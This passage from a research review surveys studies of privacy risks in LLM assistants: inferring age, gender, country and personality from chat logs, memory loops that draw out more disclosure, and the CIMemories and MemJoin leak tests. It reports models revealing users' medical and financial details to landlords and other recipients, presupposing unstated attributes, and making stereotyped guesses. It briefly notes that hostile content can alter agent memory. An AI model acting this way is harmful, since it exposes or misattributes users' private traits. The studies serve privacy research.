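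Zaman and Garimella had Llama 3.3 70B remove every message in which users directly described their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. This filter would remove a message beginning "As a single mother" but keep a question about repaying a loan. The same model then acted as the attacker, guessing each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The attacker was therefore no more capable than the filter, but it could combine messages that the filter had judged separately.

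The researchers again report F1 scores, which they calculate from precision (the share of the model's guesses for a group that are right) and recall (the share of the group's members that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When the model labeled someone a woman, it was right 76% of the time, but it identified only 50% of the women. This gives an F1 score of about 0.61 for women, compared with 0.84 for men. The overall F1 score for gender, weighted by group size, is 0.76.

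| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Trained classifier | Llama, first 5% of the history | Llama, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The classifier in the table used word frequencies, writing style and topics, and had to learn from other volunteers whose details the researchers already knew. Llama received no such examples and still did much better on country and gender, but only slightly better on age. It guessed the right age bracket 52% of the time, while always choosing the most common of the four brackets would have been right 40% of the time.

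For country and gender, the first 5% of a history gave the model about three-quarters of its final advantage over always guessing the largest group. That is fewer than 60 messages for the average volunteer. Deleting last month's chats or sharing only a short extract may therefore do little to hide these two attributes. More text could also reduce accuracy. The model correctly identified 94% of Brazilians after reading a quarter of their messages, but only 81% after reading all of them.

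The country score needs the most caution. Most Brazilians presumably write to ChatGPT in Portuguese, which identifies them easily among these four countries. Place names may also have helped. The paper's introduction describes removing them, but according to its methods section, the tool that detected names only counted disclosures. The filter did not target statements about where someone lives, so a question about bus times in Lagos could have stayed in. The score still reflects what an attacker could do with a log filtered this way, but it is weaker evidence that subtle writing habits reveal a person's country.

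Llama 3.3 is also an older open model, and the researchers ran it in compressed form. In their small preliminary test, three smaller models did worse on every attribute. A leading commercial model might infer more from the same histories, or it might refuse the task.

### Errors that follow stereotypes

The model labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It placed none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age bracket.

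To find out why, Zaman and Garimella studied 600 of the short explanations that the model wrote with its guesses. Four assumptions recurred:

- Questions about programming, Linux or finance came from men.
- Advanced technical skill suggested someone in the United States or Britain.
- Fluent English without local slang or currency suggested an American.
- An interest in modern software or careers suggested someone young.

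A model's explanation doesn't always reveal what produced its answer, but the errors fit these assumptions. The model correctly identified 75% of Nigerians, 53% of Pakistanis and 95% of Indians. It missed 140 Nigerians and Pakistanis in total, but it named the US or UK only 113 times in the whole study. The paper's introduction therefore overstates the pattern when it suggests that the model labelled all 140 as American or British. The model's precision for India implies that it also labelled about 60 people from other countries as Indian.

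As with preferences, a stereotype can be right on average and still be wrong about particular people. If 80% of the people who ask about Linux were men, a model that always answered "male" would be right 80% of the time but wrong about every woman. The model in this study guessed "male" more often than the true proportions justified. It guessed 788 men and 237 women, when the volunteers included 697 men and 360 women.

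The comparison with 212 Indian volunteers' Google and YouTube records suggests that the problem is not specific to chats. The comparison also included the videos people had watched, which were the weakest evidence for five of the six attributes. From all four kinds of record, the model failed to identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over. It correctly identified 53% of the women from their chats and 61% from their Google searches, where queries about skincare or bridal wear provided conventional cues. Women who searched for motorcycles or technical certificates were among those it misclassified. Searches also led to errors about income, since well-off people look up directions and homework help, and students with little money look up expensive products.

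### Exposure and false attribution

A correct inference exposes something the person may have chosen not to reveal, while a false one assigns them an attribute they don't have. In this study, men who wrote about technology mostly faced the first harm, and women who did the same were more likely to face the second.

If a system mistakes a woman for a man, her gender stays private in a sense, but she may not be better off. Zaman and Garimella warn that advertising systems could use such guesses to decide who sees offers of jobs, credit or housing. A guess stored in an assistant's memory can also affect later answers. She may never learn of the mistake, and she cannot correct it by deleting a message, because she never said she was a man.

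A more accurate model would make fewer false attributions but expose more people's real attributes. Letting a model decline to answer would also reduce false attributions, without requiring it to infer more about anyone. The study required a guess about every person, however thin the evidence, and offered only two genders and four age brackets. A company that built profiles the same way would store many guesses that a system able to decline would leave blank.

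Newer models also add attributes to user profiles without supporting evidence. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured this over-inference in 12 models from seven families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and attributed it to language models in general rather than to one company's training. It also compared the models' reviews of their own profiles with a separate judge's verdicts, and concluded that this kind of self-monitoring is misleading. An assistant's reported confidence in what it infers about a user may therefore give little warning of errors.

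### Personality

Personality is harder to infer than age or location, and harder to check. Psychologists often describe it with the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Official documents don't record these traits, so researchers compare a model's guesses with people's answers to a questionnaire.

In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained RoBERTa, a small model, to sort people into three levels of each personality trait. The model did better than chance in several cases, but not all. The clearest example was extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline were one in three, for instance,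 accuracy would be 48%, and the model would still be wrong about half the time.

*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a model predicted personality traits from users' chat histories, with a best accuracy of 61% for any trait. The model did well on agreeableness and emotional stability, poorly on conscientiousness, and better overall with longer histories. The researchers consider the risk to any one person quite small and worry more about large-scale use, such as propaganda tailored to personality. This seems reasonable, since a campaign that sends millions of messages can benefit from guesses that are only somewhat better than chance.

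Larger models do not necessarily infer personality reliably. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested GPT-4.1 Mini and models from Meta and DeepSeek on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The interviewees had completed a personality questionnaire in the same session. The paper emphasises the models' limitations and advises caution about using them in psychology or medicine.

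Unlike a model that reads a finished transcript, a chatbot can steer the conversation towards subjects that reveal personality, although users may then enjoy the conversation less (*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, 2024).

### Traits from network traffic alone

An observer may be able to infer personal attributes without seeing the conversation. Some assistants act as research agents, which answer a question by searching the web and reading many pages. A user can run one on their own computer to keep the question private, but the agent still has to contact the websites. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines what an internet provider or employer could learn by monitoring those visits.

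Encryption hides the pages and the user's question, but the observer can often see the name of each site, the time of the visit and the amount of data. An agent typically visits 70 to 140 sites in a short burst to answer one question, far more than a person would. For a question about reproductive health, for example, the agent might visit clinics, support forums and medical sites, and the observer can infer the subject from their names.

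Jeong and colleagues simulated the attack in three steps:

1. They took invented people, each with 32 recorded traits, and had GPT-4o write a week of questions for each, in seven sessions with three to five questions per session.
2. They ran a web agent on the questions and recorded the sites it contacted.
3. They showed a language model a few examples of site lists matched with traits, then had it infer the traits of other people from their lists.

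The attack recovered up to 19 of the 32 traits with high accuracy. In a related test, the researchers reconstructed the user's questions. By the study's own measure, they recovered over 73% of what the user wanted to do and the kind of information they wanted. The attacks remained effective when 40% of the visits were hidden.

The test probably makes traits easier to infer than in real life, because GPT-4o wrote selected traits into the questions, openly or by implication. Real people might spend the week asking questions that reveal little about them, such as how to fix a dishwasher. The scoring also gave partial credit for near misses on traits such as age. On the other hand, an internet provider could watch a household for years rather than a week.

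The attack also depends on the observer seeing site names. A virtual private network (VPN) would hide them by sending all the traffic through another company's server. An agent that runs in the cloud would hide them too, but the company that operates it would receive the user's question.

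## How memory leads users to disclose more

The attacks described so far start with a finished text, but a conversation history keeps growing. An assistant with memory influences what users add to that history, because they reply to answers that draw on what they said before. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated long series of such conversations and found that memory led users to reveal more about themselves, even though nobody had told the assistant to collect personal information.

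### A remark about changing shifts

In one of the simulated histories, a user mentions changing shifts. The remark leads to a loop with four links:

1. The assistant's summary of the session records the shifts. This is only a cue, since shift work makes some jobs more likely without naming one.
2. In a later session, the assistant writes an answer that takes the changing shifts for granted.
3. The user confirms this and adds a new detail.
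4. The next summary records the confirmation and the detail, which gives later answers more to build on.

The second link can take several forms. The assistant might state a value outright ("as a nurse, you..."), ask the user to confirm one, or presuppose one, for example by arranging a meal plan around night shifts. Kaneko and colleagues call all three "mentions". An open question such as "What do you do for work?" is not a mention, because it doesn't propose an answer.

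The loop can also continue if the user ignores the assumption. Someone who wants a meal plan has little reason to discuss what the assistant assumed about their job. The summariser had instructions to record only what the user said, but it sometimes also recorded the assistant's uncorrected assumptions.

### The same requests with and without memory

Each of the 300 simulated users was given 24 attributes of one respondent to the US Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey, including age, income, race, disability and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users. Four models played the assistant: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each user completed 80 sessions with each assistant twice, once with memory and once without, and made the same requests both times.

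In both versions, the assistant's model summarised every session, and the summaries formed the record. Only in the version with memory could the assistant read them during conversations. After every fifth session, the same model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. Because it had a full record in both versions, any difference in its guesses came from the content of the conversations.

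Kaneko and colleagues define leakage as the weighted share of attributes that the model guesses correctly:

Leakage = (1/N) Σₚ Σₐ wₐ · 1[ŷₚₐ = yₚₐ]

N is the number of users, yₚₐ is the true value of attribute a for user p, and ŷₚₐ is the model's guess. The bracket equals 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise, and "undetermined" counts as wrong. The weights wₐ add to 1. Correlated attributes, such as personal and household income, get smaller weights so that one fact does not count twice. If all the weights were equal, guessing 14 of the 24 attributes correctly would give a leakage of 58%.

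After 80 sessions, average leakage was 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without, a difference of roughly one and a half attributes per user. The gap was between five and eight points for every assistant. Most of the leakage therefore occurred even without memory, and some correct guesses would come from choosing the most common value. When the researchers gave the same records to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, leakage rose to 66.3% with memory and 58.5% without, and the gap widened slightly.

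Early in the series, memory sometimes reduced leakage. Users had less to explain and wrote less. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they averaged 212 words per session with memory and 241 without it. With Qwen, memory could reduce leakage for about the first half of the sessions. A short trial could therefore suggest that memory protects privacy, even though it increases leakage over a longer period.

### Evidence that the answers cause the disclosures

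The researchers compared how often users gave the actual value of an attribute, rather than a range or a cue, at different points in the conversations.

| User messages that gave an attribute's value | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| Opening message of later sessions | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Later messages in those sessions | 18.5% | 12.1% |

Users disclose about as much with memory as without it in the first session, when the memory is still empty, and in the opening messages of later sessions, which they write before the assistant has said anything. A clear difference appears only after the assistant has answered. With memory, 38.1% of answers carried forward a value that came only from an earlier session.

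Most of the extra disclosures confirmed details that users had already hinted at. Memory roughly doubled the rate at which users first gave the value of an attribute they had only hinted at before, from 0.7 to 1.5 per 100 messages. The rate barely changed for attributes they had never hinted at.

In two further experiments, the researchers changed the answers directly. In the first, simulated users replied to different versions of answers that originally contained mentions. Users stated or confirmed an attribute in 20.3% of replies to the original answers. This fell to 15.9% when the assistant rewrote its answer without memory, and to 16.8% when an editing model removed only the mentions. The mentions therefore explain about four-fifths of memory's effect on the next reply.

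The second experiment tested whether a mention of an attribute affects more than the next reply. For ten sessions, the editing model removed every mention of some of each user's attributes, chosen at random, but not others. If a mention affected only the next reply, this should have prevented about 9 first-time disclosures per 1,000 attributes. It prevented 21, reducing the rate from 58 to 37 per 1,000. Each mention therefore also makes later mentions and disclosures more likely.

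### Correcting the assistant or refusing to answer

About 3% of answers with memory carried forward a wrong value. Users corrected 31% of these errors and left 68% uncorrected. Of the uncorrected errors, 65% entered the new summary as facts about the user, and the model repeated 46% as guesses when it next inferred the user's attributes.

A user who corrects the assistant by saying "I rent" reveals their housing situation. Even "that's wrong" can reveal a fact if the attribute has only two possible values. For example, a user who rejects the assumption that they have health insurance reveals that they don't have it.

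Refusing to discuss an attribute can also be revealing. Kaneko and colleagues studied conversations in which they had told users not to state any of the 24 attributes and had blocked messages that did. Users without health insurance declined to discuss it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for insured users. If 10% of users lacked insurance, a refusal would raise the probability that a user was uninsured from 10% to 25%, by Bayes' rule.

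The model's guesses changed in the same direction:

| Correct guesses about health insurance | No refusal | After a refusal | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users without insurance | 27% | 41% | +14 |
| Users with insurance | 90% | 71% | −19 |

Together, these changes make up the 33-point shift towards "uninsured" that the researchers report. This is the difference between two groups, not a 33-point rise in one person's probability of being uninsured. It may also be somewhat overstated, because the model could answer "undetermined", and those answers may account for some of the 19-point fall. By the same measure, the shift was 30 points for not being a citizen and 21 for having a disability. A refusal can thus expose people who have a sensitive trait and lead the model to wrongly assign it to people who don't.

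This is a correlation, because the simulated users chose when to refuse, and it depends on what Claude considers sensitive. Models are poor at imitating such choices. In *PrivacySIM*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine models information about 1,000 real people, such as their experience with chatbots and attitudes to privacy, and had the models predict how each person had answered questions about sharing data. The best model was right 40.4% of the time. The size of the shift may therefore be quite different for real users, but refusals will be informative whenever people with something to hide refuse more often.

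### Changing messages, summaries or answers

Kaneko and colleagues tested remedies at three points in the loop: the user's message, the stored summary and the assistant's answer. The table gives averages for the Qwen and DeepSeek assistants. Claude rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence with what the user had said in earlier sessions.

| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
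|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory, no remedy | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Block messages that state an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Block messages that state or hint at one | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Anonymise users' messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Anonymise summaries before storing them | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Tell the assistant not to mention attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

When a filter blocked a message, the simulated user had to write another. The stricter filter reduced leakage the most, but answers became no better than those of an assistant without memory. This filter also needed access to the user's true attributes to recognise hints, so a provider could not use it in this form.

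For anonymisation, the researchers used a tool by Staab and colleagues that finds clues to personal attributes and rewrites the text without them. Both ways of using the tool lowered leakage below the no-memory level. They also removed much of the consistency of the assistant's answers across sessions, because the assistant could no longer refer to what the tool had deleted.

The last remedy is to add a short instruction to the assistant's prompt not to state, presuppose or ask about the listed attributes unless the user raises them in the current conversation. The assistant may still use what the user previously asked for, tried or preferred. The share of answers that mentioned these attributes fell from 54% to 12%, while helpfulness did not decline and most of the gain in coherence remained.

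The instruction is the most practical of these options, but it only removes the leakage that memory adds. The other 53% remains available to anyone who obtains the record. The instruction was also less effective in one test with a stronger attacker. When Kimi K3 read the Qwen assistant's records, leakage was 58% with the instruction, 62% with ordinary memory and 53% without memory. The average ratings could also hide cases where an attribute matters. For example, a wheelchair user looking for a flat might have to mention the wheelchair in each new conversation.

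Memory also increased leakage more when the assistant read more of the history. In separate runs with Mistral Small 4 playing the users, memory raised leakage by 11 points for Qwen and 8 for DeepSeek when the assistant read every summary. When it retrieved only the five most relevant summaries for each message, the increases were 6 and 3 points. An assistant that searches old chats may therefore encourage less disclosure than one that adds a full profile to every chat.

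### Would real people do the same?

The loop depends on how users react to an assistant's assumptions, and simulated users are an uncertain guide to this. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes them as too cooperative and rarely frustrated or disengaged, which could make them confirm assumptions too readily. But *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that four of five models simulating users contradicted the assistant more often than real ChatGPT users did in the same conversations. When the assistant challenged a user's position, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back 50% of the time and real users 21%. If the same applies to personal facts, real users would leave more of the assistant's assumptions uncorrected than simulated users do.

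There is some evidence about real people from a German household survey in which interviewers wrongly reminded respondents that they had been receiving a welfare benefit at the time of their previous interview. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, used official records to identify 280 households for which the reminder was definitely false. Of these, 64.3% did not contradict it, close to the 68% of errors that the simulated users let pass. However, many of these households had stopped receiving the benefit only months before the previous interview, and those with more complicated histories were more likely to accept the error. People would probably be quicker to notice a mistake about their marital status.

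Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot in which eight people each had 30 sessions with the DeepSeek assistant about matters in their own lives. Memory was switched on or off every five sessions, and half the participants started without it. The researchers asked participants not to state any of eight attributes, such as age, income and occupation. By the end, the model had still correctly inferred between three and six of the eight for each person. For seven participants, these included at least one they did not recall stating.

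The model correctly inferred 38 attributes, 31 of them for the first time in a session with memory. All eight participants showed this pattern, which would happen by chance in about one of 256 such pilots. During sessions with memory, participants did not comment on 80% of the assistant's mentions of attributes, but they confirmed 11%, although they had been asked not to state their attributes. The pilot supports the direction of the effect, but eight people are too few to estimate its size.

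Other studies have examined whether a chatbot's replies affect how much people disclose. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), chatbots designed to extract personal information through reciprocity obtained significantly more of it than ordinary ones. The five-day trial in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is a better comparison for everyday assistants. It randomly assigned 992 people to discuss relationships with a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile from a questionnaire, or no personal information.

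A language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts that participants shared. The count rose by about 0.16 per session without personalisation and 0.25 with memory, a significant difference (p = 0.011). Over the five days, the count averaged 3.04 without personalisation and 3.34 with memory, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.052). Participants did not rate conversations with memory as more intimate, so they may not have noticed that they were sharing more.

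This modestly supports the idea that memory increases disclosure. The counts came from an exploratory analysis, and the increase was mostly in opinions and personal experiences, whereas Kaneko and colleagues measured attributes such as income and citizenship. The effect may also depend on the product. In interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of AI companions said they shared more over time, partly because the companion remembered past conversations. One of them was more careful with ChatGPT, which felt like "the very intelligent box that I put information into".

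## How remembered details appear in the wrong task

Memory affects what an assistant discloses as well as what users disclose. In tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, a model negotiating a lease disclosed to the landlord that the state nursing board had suspended the user's licence. A message to a financial aid office included the date a doctor had raised the user's dose of blood-pressure medication, and one to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500. The requests were ordinary, and no attacker prompted the model to add these details.

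### A prompt full of irrelevant facts

These examples come from CIMemories, which puts the user's whole profile in the prompt before each task. The researchers copied the template that ChatGPT used in September 2025, under which memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". The model must then write a complete message to a given recipient for a given purpose.

In an average task, the recipient needs about 7 of the user's attributes, while about 84 others would be inappropriate to share. If the model had only a 1% chance of including each inappropriate attribute, independently of the others, about 57% of its messages would still contain at least one (1 − 0.99^84). Retrieving only a few memory entries for each task gives the model fewer opportunities to make this mistake.

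Many inappropriate facts also resemble the necessary ones. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 81.7% of the financial details the office needed, but in five attempts it also revealed 14.3% of those the office did not need. The model identified the right subject but could not reliably separate the necessary facts from the unnecessary ones.

### How CIMemories measures leaks

CIMemories has ten invented users with an average of 147 attributes each. A language model wrote these attributes around three events in each user's life, such as a promotion or a spouse's affair, and spread them across nine areas, including health, finance and housing. The researchers wrote 49 tasks by hand, each with a recipient such as a loan officer, a landlord or an employer's benefits coordinator.

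Each label applies to a single task, in keeping with contextual integrity, so the same diagnosis can be labeled necessary in a message to a doctor and inappropriate in one to a landlord.

Let R(y, a) be 1 if message y reveals the value of attribute a, and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

Violation@n = average over attributes a of [max R(y, a)]

Completeness = average over tasks t of [average of R(y, a) over the attributes that t needs]

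The first formula takes the maximum over every task where attribute a is inappropriate and over n separately generated messages for each task, so one leak in any message marks the attribute as violated. Both measures range from 0% for a model that reveals nothing to 100% for a model that reveals everything.

The chance that a remembered detail appears at least once rises quickly as a model writes more drafts. If a model has a 5% chance of mentioning a diagnosis each time it writes to a landlord, the chance that at least one of five drafts mentions it is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Someone who asks for several versions of a letter would have to check each one.

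| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

These results are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested. GPT-5's 25.1% is the share of attributes it leaked at least once when it wrote five messages for every task, not the share of messages that contained a leak. A typical attribute was inappropriate in about 26 tasks, so it had roughly 130 chances to leak.

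Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that fewer violations often come with lower completeness. GPT-4o and Qwen-3 32B fit this pattern, but GPT-5 did better than o3 on both measures, and Mistral 7B did poorly on both.

### More tasks and more memories

With one message per task, GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Generating five messages per task raised the rate to 25.1%. It would have been about 40% (1 − 0.904^5) if all attributes were equally likely to leak, and 9.6% if the same attributes leaked every time. The actual rate lies between these, so some attributes probably leak repeatedly while others leak only occasionally. A first message without a leak is therefore limited evidence that the next one won't have any.

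In a separate test with five profiles, the researchers kept the number of necessary facts constant and added more inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, while its completeness did not change. The added facts were deliberately useless for these tasks, but real profiles also accumulate facts that are irrelevant to the next letter a user requests.

### Why privacy instructions have mixed results

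One possible remedy is to add a privacy instruction. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried three instructions on GPT-5. The first asked it to include only necessary information. The second was stricter, asking for the absolute minimum and putting privacy above everything else. The third stressed that the task must succeed and that the message must contain every necessary fact. The stricter instructions reduced both violations and completeness, while the one that stressed success increased both.

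The trade-off looks gradual, although the paper describes models as sharing everything or nothing. That description still suggests a plausible explanation, which is that an instruction to be careful can make a model less likely to share facts in general without helping it identify which ones the landlord needs.

A more specific instruction worked better in a later study, *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026). Models were told to consider who was disclosing a fact, who would receive it and what the task was, and to include the fact only if the person it concerned could reasonably expect that use. This reduced leakage by about 60% on average, with almost no change in completeness. The study used smaller models and a different measure, so it does not show that the same wording would have worked for GPT-5. Training can also reduce violations, as *It Takes Two* (2026) found with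 a small Qwen model.

### Who decides what counts as a leak

In CIMemories, GPT-5 judged whether each attribute was appropriate for each task. It played three kinds of people from older privacy surveys: one who distrusts organisations, one who weighs benefits against intrusion, and one who is mostly unconcerned. It made ten judgements in each role, and the researchers labelled an attribute only when all 30 agreed. This left about 56 attributes unlabelled in an average task, so the test omits many of the difficult cases.

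GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and labels that matched its own judgments of what is appropriate may have raised its score. A second model, DeepSeek-R1, judged which facts each message revealed, counting a fact only if the message explicitly stated the entire value. A letter that mentioned "my recent health problems" would not count as revealing a diagnosis, although the landlord would still learn that the writer had been unwell.

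Hannoon and colleagues decided against using CIMemories for their main experiments because many of its memories make sense only alongside others. For example, one introduces a user's girlfriend after several memories that refer to the user only as "he". They also found that a large part of the released dataset had blank labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

Human labels would not remove all the uncertainty. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) recruited 599 people to judge messages that AI agents had written. Pairs of annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked sensitive information. The researchers selected scenarios where models tended to leak, so agreement on everyday messages could differ. Still, a small gap between two models on such a test may depend on whose norms the labels follow.

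Developers have started to run such tests themselves. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) lists contextual privacy among the behaviours the company evaluated before release.

### When two agents talk

Sharma and colleagues extended CIMemories to conversations between two agents, which give an assistant several chances to disclose something rather than the one it has in a letter. One agent acts for the user, and the other plays the recipient, such as a psychiatrist or landlord. The recipient has its own profile, and each agent can access only its own memories. Pairing each of the ten profiles with the other nine across 49 tasks produced 4,410 combinations.

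Leakage here is the share of inappropriate attributes that the user's agent revealed at any point in a conversation. It is much lower than Violation@5 because it covers one conversation at a time. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, leakage rose from about 1.6% in one-turn conversations to 4.9% in six-turn ones. With 84 inappropriate attributes, the average for a CIMemories task, that would be an increase from about one leaked attribute to four.

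Only one of the three models compared showed this threefold increase, which the paper emphasises. Leakage stayed at about 2.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and below 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the six-turn conversations, leakage from most models peaked in the first or second turn. A longer conversation can therefore add leaks, but a user would need to check the opening messages most carefully.

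The two studies found different effects from reasoning before answering. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that it reduced violations by a Qwen model with little effect on completeness. Sharma and colleagues found that reasoning versions of models leaked slightly more, for example 2.2% against 1.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the reasoning version of that model also shared more of what the task needed, 33% against 28%, so it may have leaked more simply because it said more.

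Sharma and colleagues suggest that capability and leakage are structurally linked, since none of their seven models combined high completeness with low leakage. That seems too broad a conclusion to draw from two families of open models, particularly since a privacy instruction in the same study reduced leakage without lowering completeness.

Remembered details can also leak through memory that several people's agents share. In *PiSAs* (2026), adding a shared store alongside private memories helped agents complete tasks and roughly halved the number of messages between them. Leaks in those messages fell from 15.9% to 11.7%. However, the shared store had a violation rate of 35.8%, and the overall rate at which information became visible to the wrong users rose from 11.0% to 36.5%. Hostile content can also alter an agent's memory or extract private details from it, a risk covered by several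 studies cited in *Authorization Before Context* (2026).

### Facts that no single session contains

CIMemories gives the model complete facts, but an assistant can also disclose something it worked out from several conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to note the date of an appointment. In another session, the user mentions the booking code. A later session includes a public directory entry that links the code to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. When the user then asks for a packing list for the appointment, the assistant might mention the counselling, even though the list does not require it.

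Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases of this kind. Three language models checked that no single session revealed the sensitive fact, and at least two of the three had to recover it from the full history. The researchers then ran the sessions through six memory systems and had the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, answer an ordinary request, with instructions not to volunteer unnecessary private facts. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

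The assistant disclosed the fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, compared with 22.9% when the prompt contained the full history. Part of this reduction came from the memory systems losing information. LangMem, which had the lowest disclosure rate, supplied all three details to the model only about 60% of the time. But memory sometimes made disclosure more likely. With another system, A-Mem, the model disclosed the fact in 40 cases, including 15 where it had not done so after reading the full history.

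Yang and colleagues also replaced the names and identifiers that linked separate records to the same person. They compared 207 cases in which the service, place and date were still visible afterwards:

| What the model read | Disclosed with links | Disclosed without links |
|---|---|---|
| Records from A-Mem | 16.4% | 7.7% |
| Records from MemGPT | 15.0% | 1.9% |
| Original sessions, listed separately | 25.6% | 8.7% |

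Disclosure fell sharply even though the sensitive details remained. Checking memory entries one at a time would therefore miss much of this risk. The date in the example is harmless when the assistant saves it and becomes revealing only after the directory entry arrives.

The percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens to ordinary users, because the researchers built every case to contain a hidden fact. The scoring also leaves out partial disclosures, such as naming the service without the place or date. Language models judged the answers, and the researchers have not yet compared these judgements systematically with human ones.

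### Harmless training that weakens privacy

A model's handling of private information can also change after its developer has tested it. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on examples of a particular job. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that this can make a model share private information more freely, even when the examples contain no privacy violations.

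They wrote two sets of answers to 3,000 office requests, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document. In one set, the assistant used any emails or files that seemed relevant. In the other, it asked the user first. The answers in both sets completed the tasks equally well, and using the information was appropriate for an office assistant.

Training on the first set reduced six models' accuracy on PrivacyLens by an average of 70.2% relative to the original models. PrivacyLens tests whether an agent makes the right choice about sharing information. On CIMemories, which is closer to the problem of remembered details, the average fall was about 15%, so the 70.2% figure overstates the effect on how models handle those details. A 15% fall is still substantial for training that seemed harmless. Training on the cautious set changed the results by less than 1.5%.

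Training on existing datasets had a similar but smaller effect on PrivacyLens accuracy, which fell by 20–24% after training on empathetic conversations, 17–19% after customer support and 19–20% after code that printed its internal variables for debugging. School maths problems had almost no effect. Goel and colleagues suggest that training on the harmful datasets leads a model to treat everything in its context as available for use.

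Training on empathetic conversations and customer support changed the models' scores on a general safety test by at most two percentage points and did not worsen their common-sense reasoning. A company that ran only those tests would miss the problem. The experiments mostly used OpenAI models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may be more resistant.

### Traces in text that never mentions a memory

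All these tests look for disclosures in what a model writes or chooses. But a memory can influence a message without appearing in it, for example by changing its length, tone or emphasis. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these changes are detectable.

The researchers used 15 attributes from one CIMemories profile. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote messages for ordinary tasks with different combinations of these attributes in its context. The researchers trained a small classifier to judge from a message whether a particular memory had been in the context. They compared it with a language model that looked only for explicit repetition of the memory.

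The main measure, advantage, is the share of present memories a method detects minus the share of absent ones it wrongly reports. The classifier scored 0.319 and the text-reading model scored 0.058. In one example, the classifier detected a memory that the message never discussed.

The classifier detected 64% of the memories that were present, but also flagged about 32% of those that were absent. If each memory were present half the time, two-thirds of its positive answers would be right. At the text-reading model's much lower false-alarm rate, the classifier detected 14.0% of the memories, compared with 8.2% for the text-reading model. This is far from a reliable way to read someone's profile, and the result covers only one model and one invented person. But it shows that a message can pass a check for disclosures and still contain evidence of what the model remembered.

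The classifier detects whether a memory was present, but not its contents. For some memories, this makes little difference to privacy. For example, someone who learns that a note about a pregnancy influenced a message has learned the sensitive fact.

### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent that acts for a user also reveals information through its decisions, even if it never describes the user or shows anyone its memory. Suppose a business contact asks someone's agent to suggest a restaurant and does not mention diet. If the agent leaves out steakhouses and recommends vegetarian places, the contact has some evidence that the user is vegetarian. If it later chooses vegetarian catering for a meeting, the evidence is stronger.

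*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an outsider could infer this way. The outsider could make ordinary requests and observe the agent's answers and actions, but had no access to its records. The researchers compared the outsider's claims about users with the information the agents were using, and scored the match with F1.

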